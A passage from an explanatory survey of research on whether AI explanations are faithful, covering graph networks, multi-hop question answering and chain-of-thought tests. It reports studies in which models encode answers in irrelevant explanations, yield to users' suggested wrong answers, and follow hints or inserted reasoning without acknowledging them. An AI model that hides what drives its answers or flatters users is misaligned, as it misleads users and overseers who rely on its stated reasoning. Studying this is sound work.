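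One reason is leakage. Many extractors give unwanted edges a low score instead of removing them, so some of their information still reaches the classifier. Information can also leak when a classifier receives node vectors that the extractor has already mixed with those of their neighbours. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, tried to close these leaks, with mixed results. Forcing scores to exactly zero raised one network's faithfulness score from 33 to 46 on a dataset of artificial graphs without reducing its accuracy. The same change reduced another network's accuracy from 92% to 53% on a different dataset.

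A more serious problem remains even if nothing leaks. The extractor has access to the whole graph, so it can compute the answer and then choose a subgraph that encodes it. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes, where the task is to decide whether there are more blue than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "yes". The model is then perfectly accurate, even though its explanation never includes a red or blue node. A question-answering system could do the same by highlighting a comma whenever the answer is 1966 and a full stop whenever it is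 1991.

Azzolin and colleagues proved that several well-known designs can reach the best possible accuracy while giving irrelevant explanations. They then trained three designs on four datasets to give such explanations and succeeded in 11 of the 12 cases, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

This also happened without deliberate manipulation. A network called SMGNN, trained normally to recognise handwritten digits, highlighted background pixels and was still right 86.8% of the time. Another network, DIR, judged the sentiment of sentences with 82.5% accuracy while highlighting punctuation and common function words. Azzolin and colleagues had limited DIR to a much smaller explanation than its designers intended, which probably made the code more likely to develop.

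Other networks gave good explanations under the same conditions. GSAT highlighted the digit itself, and SMGNN picked out emotional words in the sentiment task. The same design can therefore be faithful on one dataset but not another, and the person training it can't easily control whether it will be.

Standard tests often miss these failures. Many remove random edges outside the explanation and check whether the prediction changes, but deleting edges has no effect on a network that counts nodes. Azzolin and colleagues propose a broader test, EST, which adds different parts of the original graph back to the explanation and looks for any combination that changes the prediction. On the deliberately misleading red-and-blue explanations, two standard tests rejected between 0% and 11%, while EST rejected about 48%. EST may wrongly reject some faithful explanations, because a partial graph can change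 a network's prediction just by being unusual. It also can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation that contains everything necessary. For example, GSAT passed perfectly on the sentiment task by highlighting the entire sentence.

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, give a more encouraging result. When a self-explaining network runs again on its own explanation, it often produces a different one. But on datasets with known important edges, the scores of those edges stayed mostly stable, and the changes were concentrated among unimportant ones. Tai and colleagues use this to correct the scores:

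new score = max(0, (1 − η × change) × old score)

With η set to 1, an edge whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.75 on the second run gets a corrected score of 0.76, and one that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 gets 0.32. The correction consistently improved explanations and required only about 4–6% more computation. It removes noise but wouldn't expose a code, because an extractor run again on the green node alone would count zero red and zero blue nodes and select green again.

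Small explanations can also be unfaithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) shows that some self-explaining networks look for the smallest subgraph that is enough to give the label, but a faithful explanation should include everything that contributed to the prediction. On some tasks, the smallest subgraph has a faithfulness score of zero.

A perfectly faithful explanation may be useless. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) considered ordinary graph networks that always give different neighbourhoods different vectors. In these networks, every node that can send a message to the output has some effect on it, however small, so if the network classifies whole graphs, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. GraphMask avoids this by allowing small changes in the output, so its explanations are faithful only within a chosen tolerance.

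### What the messages contain

Suppose GraphMask keeps the message from Flinders to 1966 and replaces the one from Flinders to Adelaide. That would be good evidence that the model used the connection between Flinders and 1966. But the message is still a vector, and the mask reveals no more about its meaning than an attention weight does. Edge labels wouldn't settle what the message means either, given the results from the soft counter and the corrupted graphs.

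A mask over the graph also can't reveal reasoning that happens before the first message. In the role-labelling task, GraphMask kept 16% of the messages in a version that used only a graph network, but 4% in one that first processed the sentence with an LSTM. The versions had different numbers of graph layers, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a text encoder can make some of the graph's messages unnecessary. The WikiHop model used GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every context. A model built on BERT may link Gebbie to 1966 before the graph stage, and a mask could then discard most of the graph without showing how the model made the connection.

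Some systems add a component to find a readable path. *GNN2R* (Wang, Rossetto and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph network to shortlist answers from a knowledge graph. It then extracts paths that link each candidate to the entities in the question, rewrites them as sentences, and uses a language model to choose the set that best matches the question. For a question about someone born in California who directed a film starring Michael Keaton, the chosen facts are that Tim Burton was born in California and directed the 1989 film *Batman*, in which Keaton appeared. A user can check the answer against these facts, but can't tell from them why the graph network shortlisted Burton.

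## When a model answers directly, does it follow the sub-questions inside?

Many question-answering models read a question and return an answer without writing any steps. A decomposition of the question into sub-questions explains such an answer only if the model computed something like those steps. Researchers have looked for such steps by asking models the sub-questions separately, and by examining and changing their *hidden states*, the vectors a model computes between its input and output.

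### Asking the sub-questions separately

In the simplest test, the same model answers the full question and each of its two sub-questions in separate runs. The second sub-question includes the correct bridge entity, so a mistake on the first can't affect it. In the Gebbie example, the right answers are "Flinders University" for the first sub-question and "1966" for both the second sub-question and the full question. Marking each answer right or wrong gives eight possible combinations.

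| Full question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | What the result suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model made both hops | It can make both hops but took a shortcut on the full question |
| Right | Wrong | Right | It reached 1966 without finding Flinders | It found Flinders while answering the full question but misread the first sub-question |
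| Right | Right | Wrong | It reached 1966 without the fact about Flinders | It has the fact but misread the second sub-question |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It guessed or matched a pattern | Both sub-questions are unlike the questions it was trained on |
| Wrong | Right | Right | It has both facts but can't combine them | It misread the full question, which is longer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The second hop failed | It tried a shortcut that led to the wrong answer |
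| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The first hop failed | It found Flinders in the full question but didn't use it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both hops failed | It gave acceptable answers in a form that the scoring rejects |

None of these results is conclusive, because the model answers the sub-questions and the full question in separate runs. A right answer to a sub-question shows that the model can make that hop, but it may not have done so while answering the full question. A wrong answer shows only that the model failed on that wording.

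Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, ran this test on 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA's distractor setting. They generated the sub-questions with DecompRC's splitting method, and an annotator checked and corrected them. They tested DecompRC and two graph-based models, DFGN and Cognitive Graph. When DFGN answered the full question correctly, it still failed at least one sub-question 60.4% of the time, compared with 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for Cognitive Graph.

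Some of these failures come from strict scoring, which rejects "1986 to 2013" when the reference is "from 1986 to 2013". With a looser rule that accepts close matches, the rates fall to about 49%, 38% and 39%. The wording of the sub-questions probably contributes to the failures too. DFGN's F1 was 71.96 on the full questions but 60.83 on the second sub-questions, even though these have the same answers as the full questions and name the bridge entity.

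The counts from Tang and colleagues also let us calculate how much each hop mattered. The table shows how often each model answered the full question correctly, depending on which sub-questions it had answered correctly.

| Sub-questions answered correctly | DFGN | DecompRC | Cognitive Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 82% | 91% | 88% |
| Second only | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| First only | 36% | 28% | 20% |
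| Neither | 31% | 32% | 16% |

A model that follows the intended route should get the final answer wrong when it gets the first sub-question wrong. Failing the first sub-question made no difference to DFGN's final answers and very little to DecompRC's. Cognitive Graph depended on the first sub-question somewhat more, but it still answered three-quarters of the full questions correctly when it could answer only the second sub-question.

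DecompRC's result is surprising because it is designed to answer sub-questions. However, it can also return the answer it gets from the unsplit question. The test submits each sub-question as a new question, so DecompRC may try to split it again. Its failures are therefore weak evidence that the steps it displays are wrong, but displaying readable steps didn't make it much more consistent than Cognitive Graph.

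### Generative models and other languages

In *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) applied the test to models that write an answer instead of selecting words from a text. UnifiedQA answers from memory, while RAG reads passages, which the researchers chose for it in this experiment. When both sub-answers were right, UnifiedQA answered 85% of the full questions correctly and RAG 88%. When only the second sub-answer was right, UnifiedQA answered 46% correctly and RAG 75%. The first hop therefore mattered much more for UnifiedQA than for RAG.

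In one case, a model wrongly named the Indianapolis Colts as the winners of the 2006 NFC championship, but when asked where the winning team plays, it gave the stadium of the Seattle Seahawks, the actual winners. Other cases are weaker evidence that the model did not follow the sub-questions, because some first sub-questions in this dataset have several answers and the scoring requires all of them, although the full question may need only one.

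Jiang and colleagues also checked whether each model gave the same answer, right or wrong, when it worked through the sub-questions as when it answered the full question directly. For the sub-questions, they put the model's own answer to the first into the second. The two final answers matched 36% of the time for UnifiedQA and 65% for RAG. This check is useful because a model that follows the same steps in both cases should also make the same mistakes.

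In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) ran a newer version of the test on the language model Gemma-3-27B, with documents in five languages. They first discarded every question that a model could answer without all the necessary documents, which removed many shortcuts and the questions that the model could answer from memory. With everything in English, Gemma failed at least one sub-question in 12% of the questions it answered correctly. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, it failed the first sub-question alone in 33%.

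The English figure is much lower than those from 2020, but they aren't directly comparable. Gemma is a stronger model, it received only the two necessary documents instead of ten paragraphs, and the filter had removed the questions whose sub-questions were easiest to bypass.

Meng and colleagues then examined the cases where Gemma answered the full question but not the first sub-question. They erased words from each document and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The document containing the bridge entity accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and in most settings its share was higher in these cases than when Gemma answered everything correctly. Gemma was evidently using that document even though it couldn't name the bridge entity when asked, so it is risky to treat every failed first sub-question as proof of a shortcut. However, a document can influence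 an answer without supplying the intended intermediate fact.

### Composition failure

A *composition failure* occurs when a model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the full question wrong. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the full question asks who was president in 2011 of the country where Corona Light is made. A model correctly answered that Corona Light is made in Mexico and that Mexico's president in 2011 was Felipe Calderón. But it answered the full question with Juan Manuel Santos, who was president of Colombia.

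Published rates of composition failure are hard to compare because they use different denominators. The highest rate Meng and colleagues report is 18% of wrong answers, when everything is in Chinese. Their English figure is 14%, and their averages for mixed languages range from 5% to 11%. Jiang and colleagues' results imply rates of 15% and 12%, but these are shares of the questions where both sub-answers were right. Calculated the same way, the 2020 results give 18% for DFGN, 9% for DecompRC and 12% for Cognitive Graph.

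Composition failure occurs, but it is not the main source of Gemma's errors. In every setting that Meng and colleagues report, at least 82% of Gemma's wrong answers came with a wrong sub-answer. When they gave Gemma the sub-questions in order, its average F1 on the composition failures rose from 7.16 to 39.77.

A model trained on single hops doesn't automatically learn to combine them. When Jiang and colleagues trained RAG only on one-hop questions, its exact match score on multi-hop questions was 34.03, compared with 60.32 when the training included multi-hop questions. Joining the two sub-questions end to end and adding them to the training data raised the lower score to 53.93.

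### How a model can skip a hop

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a reserve called the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The intended route is:

1. Find the paragraph about the reserve, which protects the habitat of the bonobo.
2. Find the paragraph about the bonobo, which gives its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee".

But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal. A model can look for an animal with a former name, find "pygmy chimpanzee" and ignore the reserve. It may then fail when asked which animal the reserve protects, even though it can give the bonobo's former name. The result would be a right answer, a wrong first sub-answer and a right second one, the combination that was so common in 2020. A paragraph about another ape with a former name would block this shortcut.

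Min and colleagues counted 27 real multi-hop questions in 100. Yang and colleagues had earlier estimated a higher share, judging that 42% of a sample of HotpotQA questions require the reader to identify a bridge entity first. The figures differ partly because the 42% concerns only the form of the question, not the paragraphs that come with it.

Models can often answer with only a small part of the question. Min and colleagues cut each question to at most five words, starting from the question word, which would reduce the Gebbie question to "what year?" The F1 of their one-paragraph model fell only from 67.08 to 52.13. Malon and Bai gave a one-hop reading model the paragraph containing the answer. Its exact match score was 27.6 with the original two-hop question and 14.7 with their system's follow-up question. Badly written follow-up questions explain part of this gap, but many of the original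 questions evidently didn't need rewriting.

Choosing harder distractors doesn't fully solve the problem. When Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with paragraphs that their one-paragraph model rated likely to contain the answer, its F1 dropped to 46.84. Retraining on similar distractors raised F1 to 60.10, even though the model still couldn't combine paragraphs.

### Building questions that need both hops

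In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built a dataset from one-hop questions instead of asking people to write multi-hop questions from scratch. They reason that if a model gets each hop right with probability p, and the hops are independent, it completes k hops with probability pᵏ. If it can answer the last sub-question without the earlier ones with probability r, this shortcut succeeds more often whenever r > pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and two hops, pᵏ is 0.64, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time succeeds more often than following both hops.

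To keep r low, Trivedi and colleagues removed the bridge entity's name from the second sub-question and checked whether trained models could still answer it. For the Gebbie question, the models would be given "In what year was ___ founded?" with ten paragraphs. If only one paragraph gave a founding year, the models would probably answer 1966, and the pair would fail the check. A pair also failed if the models could answer the first sub-question without any text. Only 26.5% of the second sub-questions passed. The researchers then supplied 20 paragraphs with each finished question. They took the distractors from paragraphs that answer other questions in their collection, which makes the distractors harder to rule out.

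These measures made a large difference. With equal amounts of training data, a model that could read only one paragraph scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. A broader score for how well a model can do without connecting the facts was 68.8 on HotpotQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue. When Trivedi and colleagues built a version of MuSiQue without the checks on either sub-question, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2, so the two checks account for much of the improvement.

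Some shortcuts remain. About a fifth of the second sub-questions in the finished validation set would have failed if Trivedi and colleagues had repeated the check. They therefore made a stricter version that pairs each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack a necessary fact. A model scores on a pair only if it recognises which copy it can answer. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this version, and the best model that could read several paragraphs scored 34.8.

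MuSiQue also allows a fairer comparison between direct answers and explicit decomposition. On the test set, a model that answered directly scored 52.3 F1, and one that used the same kind of reader on predicted sub-questions scored 49.0. On the validation set, the decomposition model did better, scoring 49.8 to the direct model's 47.3. Decomposition reduces accuracy little, if at all, on this dataset, perhaps because direct models can't gain as much from skipping hops.

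### Finding the bridge entity in hidden states

Testing sub-questions separately can't show what happens inside a model as it answers the full question, but examining its hidden states can. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) studied LLaMA-2 with 45,595 unfinished sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula.

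For the first hop, they took the hidden state x at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and passed it through the model's output layer, which normally predicts the next word. This gives a recall score for the start of Stevie Wonder's name:

recall(x) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) W), read off at "Stevie"

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W is the output layer's matrix. The first hop counts as successful if this score is higher than the score for a phrase that refers to someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". That happened in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

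For the second hop, they moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that increases recall fastest:

x′ = x + α∇recall(x)

Here α sets the size of the change. If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, its output should become more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so the second hop didn't become more common with model size.

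Both tests succeeded together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The rate varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) showed strong evidence of both hops, which the researchers defined as joint success in more than 64% of cases. These results come from the best-scoring layer and count any change in the right direction, however small. But the test examines one layer at a time, so it could miss a route spread over several layers.

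A model can pass this test and still give the wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models and measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them to reach the right answer. Their dataset, SOCRATES, excludes questions whose starting entity and answer occur together in any of 4.8 billion documents, because a model could have learned to associate the two directly. They also excluded cases where a model could guess the answer without the starting entity or where its response spelled out the intermediate step.

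GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% of these questions when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5.7% when it was a year. Its overall rate was 7.6%, mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. When GPT-4o could write its steps first, it succeeded on 92.8%. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, although the larger models tested were only slightly better at combining facts without writing out their steps.

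Without the precautions against shortcuts, the average success rate was about three times as high, so many right answers to ordinary questions probably come from learned associations or guesses. A two-step explanation given with a direct answer is more believable if the bridge is a country than if it is a year. In the Gebbie question the bridge is a university, and SOCRATES contains only 25 questions about when someone's university was founded, too few for a reliable success rate.

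### Why the second hop often fails

One explanation is the order of the model's layers. According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), the lower layers identify the bridge entity, and the upper layers use it to find the answer. If the model identifies Stevie Wonder too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his mother. The researchers tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. This often produced the right answer where the model had previously failed, so the model had found useful information, but too late for the remaining layers to use it.

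*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests a different cause. A model may learn from one text that Russ's spouse is Hay, and from another that Hay was born in Showing. Hay is an output in the first fact but an input in the second, and the vector that makes the model write "Hay" may not work as a key for looking up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down avoids this problem because the model then reads "Hay" as an ordinary input. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes that models can overcome the mismatch by learning to map the bridge entity (here, Hay) to itself, and reports signs that large models learn this during pretraining.

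Either explanation would fit the studies summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). In those studies, the upper layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved. Finding "Stevie" in a hidden state therefore does not show that the answer depends on it.

### Changing the bridge entity

Stronger evidence comes from replacing the bridge entity inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers traced the answer through *features*, patterns of internal activity that they had matched to concepts. Features for "Texas" and for naming a capital both contributed to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered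 "Sacramento", according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the paper.

The question still mentioned Dallas, so a simple association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that change. The model must have been using the intermediate state to choose the capital. But this is a single, very familiar example whose bridge is a state, so it can't show how often models answer through an intermediate step.

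*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends this kind of intervention to models that process both images and text. Replacing the internal components for a starting concept could redirect the final answer to a multi-hop question. This result is weaker evidence of an intermediate step than the Texas experiment provides, because a direct association between the starting concept and the answer could produce the same effect.

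Models that write out their reasoning can also take hidden steps. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models retrieved and used a bridge entity before writing out the steps. In such cases, the model may have chosen its answer before it writes the sub-question that seems to lead to it.

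## Does a model act on the sub-questions and sub-answers it writes?

Researchers can test whether written sub-questions influence an answer by changing what the model wrote and checking whether its answer changes. They can also add something misleading to the question and check whether it affects the answer without appearing in the written steps.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues did both in 2023. They compared chain of thought with chain-of-thought decomposition (the model writes and answers sub-questions in one pass) and factored decomposition (the model answers each sub-question in a separate context). They tested one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions only), StrategyQA (questions whose necessary steps aren't spelled out), OpenBookQA, and TruthfulQA (questions people often get wrong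 because of common misconceptions).

### How the tests work

The question "Did The Shins form before Paramore?" can illustrate all the tests. The correct answer is yes, and the written steps give 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore.

In the *truncation* test, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each step and ask the model for the answer. If the model already answers "yes" when it has only the date for The Shins, it didn't need the written date for Paramore. The truncation score is roughly how often the shortened reasoning leads to a different answer from the full reasoning, averaged over all the cutoff points.

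In the *corruption* test, the researchers give the model one step in a separate context and tell it to add a mistake, such as changing Paramore's date to 1994. They put the altered step back, have the model write the remaining steps again, and ask for the answer. They do this for three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning.

In the *biased-context* test, the user suggests a wrong answer, for instance by saying that they think the answer is "no". The drop in accuracy measures how much this hint influences the model. The researchers never saw the model mention the hint in its reasoning, so when an answer followed the hint, the written steps left out part of what caused that answer. In another version of the test, the correct option is "A" in every worked example in the prompt, which might lead the model to favour "A".

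### What the tests found

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when every example's answer is "A" | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | None (a gain of 2.1) |

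Factored decomposition had the best result on every faithfulness test and the lowest accuracy of the three methods. It was still more accurate than the same model answering without written reasoning, which scored 79.7% with worked examples in the prompt. The three methods scored almost the same on the "A" test, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the small gain to noise.

Writing sub-questions in a single pass made the model more open to the user's hint. It lost 29.1 points, compared with 21.3 for an ordinary chain of thought and 16.6 when it answered from worked examples without reasoning. Of the methods that used sub-questions, only the one with separate contexts resisted the hint better than a chain of thought did, so the table does not show that sub-questions alone make reasoning more faithful.

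Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the faithfulness scores on a common scale and take a simple average, without claiming which test matters most. On this basis they rank chain-of-thought decomposition as more faithful than a chain of thought. Decomposition has the higher average because of its large advantage on inserted mistakes. Someone mainly worried about hidden influences would rank the two methods the other way round.

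Factored decomposition was the least accurate method under normal conditions but the most accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. Subtracting the losses caused by the suggestion from the original scores gives 72.6% for factored decomposition, 64.7% for a chain of thought and 56.5% for chain-of-thought decomposition.

### Why separate contexts helped and the format alone did not

Radhakrishnan and colleagues had expected the format to reduce bias, because a biased set of sub-questions and answers might be harder for a model to write than a biased argument. They don't explain why the opposite happened, but the corruption test suggests a reason. A hint can act through the written reasoning only if it affects the text and the text affects the final answer. Sub-questions seem to strengthen the text's effect on the final answer. If the hint is still in the context while the model writes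 its sub-answers, more of the bias also reaches the final answer.

Suppose the hint spoils the reasoning on 40 out of 100 questions in either format. The hint then causes 20 wrong answers if the final answer follows the spoiled reasoning half the time, and 30 if it does so three-quarters of the time. Factored decomposition can reduce the number of questions with spoiled reasoning, because the call that looks up Paramore's date never receives the user's opinion.

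*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, fits this account. It checks the reasoning and the final answer separately for *sycophancy*, which here means giving in to a user's wrong opinion. In most cases either both were sycophantic or neither was, and the average gap between the two was 1.39% in single exchanges and 0.77% in longer ones. The user's opinion evidently tends to affect the reasoning as well as the answer. But the same pattern would appear if the models chose an answer first and then wrote reasoning to match, so it doesn't prove that the opinion affected the answer through the written reasoning.

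Separate contexts can also reduce a bias simply by losing information. In another test by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, users described their beliefs and then asked a related question about philosophy, politics or language technology. An unbiased model should disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with a chain of thought. The researchers don't count this as a gain in faithfulness, because the model openly discussed the user's views in its reasoning, so their influence wasn't hidden. Factored decomposition also probably did better only because the sub-questions were badly phrased and left those views out.

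### Does sensitivity prove faithfulness?

The truncation and corruption tests measure whether a model's answer depends on the sub-questions and sub-answers it writes. This is related to faithfulness but is not the same, because a model can fail the tests even when the text describes its reasoning accurately, and it can pass them when the text omits reasons that affected the answer.

A low truncation score can simply mean that the questions were easy. The model answered about four in five correctly without any written reasoning, so it could often reach the same answer from a shortened text. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions also had only two options here, so even a guess would match the original answer half the time. In the corruption test, a model's answer can likewise stay the same even though the model hasn't ignored its reasoning. For example, after reading that Paramore formed in 1994,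 it might write in a later step that the date was wrong and correct it.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two-thirds of the corrupted texts contained mistakes that should almost certainly have changed the answer. They conclude that the test underestimates how much the model relies on its reasoning, because the other mistakes were harmless. But even with factored decomposition, the best method, only 33.6% of answers changed, so about half of the serious mistakes seem to have had no effect.

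The prompt may also have helped factored decomposition. Its final-step instructions tell the model that the sub-answers have been carefully selected for accuracy and that it should "defer to them on all matters". The prompts for the other two methods only ask for the most likely answer based on the reasoning above. A model that follows the instruction to defer will accept a false sub-answer and resist a user who contradicts a true one, which would improve its scores on both tests. This instruction could account for some of the advantage of separate contexts, but it can't explain why inserted mistakes affected chain-of-thought decomposition more than a chain of thought, because neither method included it. Giving all three methods the same instruction would settle how much it contributed.

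#### Text that matters but leaves out the reason

A model can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits the real cause of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, demonstrated this with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." They selected cases where the hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it, then separated two effects on the probability p of the suggested answer:

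direct effect = average of p(question with hint, original text) − p(question, original text)

indirect effect = average of p(question, text written with hint) − p(question, original text)

The original text is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint. To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep this text. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but supply the reasoning the model wrote when it had the hint. If the suggested answer is still more likely, the hint must be affecting the answer through the text.

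With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets in the main experiment, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning was not just an excuse written after the fact. They also conclude that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any explanation in words must leave something out.

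They support this by having the models write out their reasoning many times. With 16 attempts, Gemma-3-4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but the other two small models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference for these models when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting. The program that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests from the paper using only texts that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

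Their argument shows that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that it ignored its written reasoning. But someone who relies on the model's argument for "A" still needs to know whether the model made it because a professor had endorsed "A". If the text omits this, the fact that it influenced the answer makes it more likely to mislead.

#### Bias in the questions and in the final step

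Even with factored decomposition, a hint can influence which sub-questions the model writes. If the user suggests that The Shins formed after Paramore, the model might write a sub-question about when The Shins' current members first played together instead of when the band formed. An accurate answer from a separate call could then support the wrong conclusion. Every written step would be true even though the hint had biased the choice of sub-question.

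The final step can also reach a conclusion that the sub-answers don't support. In one published example, the question is when to watch out for vampires, and the right option is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. In the sub-answers from factored decomposition, the model wrote that vampires don't exist in folklore, that they are active at night, and that the time to watch out for them is during a new moon. It then chose "in dark places", which none of the sub-answers mentioned. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that sub-answers sometimes supported several options, and the model didn't explain how it chose between them.

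They acknowledge that the final step can ignore sub-answers that don't fit a bias, but they expect this to do less damage than bias in the reasoning itself. The remaining loss of 9.2 points is consistent with that. Their experiment can't show how much of this loss came from the choice of sub-questions and how much from the final step, because the hint was present in both. Showing the hint in only one step at a time would separate the two.

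Their broader defence is that several fairly independent tests support the same conclusion. They acknowledge the main limits, which are that nobody can check the scores against the model's true reasoning and that they tested only one model on four sets of questions. There seems to be no direct replication with a newer model, so the evidence that separate contexts improve faithfulness still comes mainly from this experiment.

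### Do newer reasoning models mention the hints they follow?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Researchers have tested many of them with hints, but the models reasoned in free form rather than by factored decomposition.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question had six versions with different hints towards a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently more likely to acknowledge the hint.

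These rates are much higher than some earlier ones. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 74.8% of the time. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies used different criteria, so the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became more transparent.

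The choice of criterion can make a large difference. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for key phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table leaves out a sixth hint, which reordered the options and involved no text.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
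|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The expert hint is the closest to the one Radhakrishnan and colleagues used. Almost every model's reasoning mentioned the expert, but the main judge classified only about half of these texts as presenting the expert's opinion as a reason for the answer. A model can mention the expert's view, give an unrelated argument, and then choose the expert's answer.

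People who read only the final response would learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Many products show users only the response or a summary, so an acknowledgement in the reasoning may not reach the user.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers add a sentence to the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out of its answer, with either a mild excuse or an openly hostile one. They then check whether the model explains why Einstein is missing. As the title indicates, models tend to follow the added text but leave it out when they explain their answers, which is close to the opposite of what a user would hope for from an explicit route.

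#### Hints that arrive through search

A system that searches for each sub-question gets most of its information from tools, so a misleading hint could come from a retrieved document instead of the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared these two sources in 15 models with downloadable weights. They gave each model information about a user's preferences, such as their political views, and asked for advice on a related matter, such as a vote on resettling refugees. The same information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

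Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to state a decision to adapt the answer to the user. They then calculated how often a model adapted without stating this:

hidden adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

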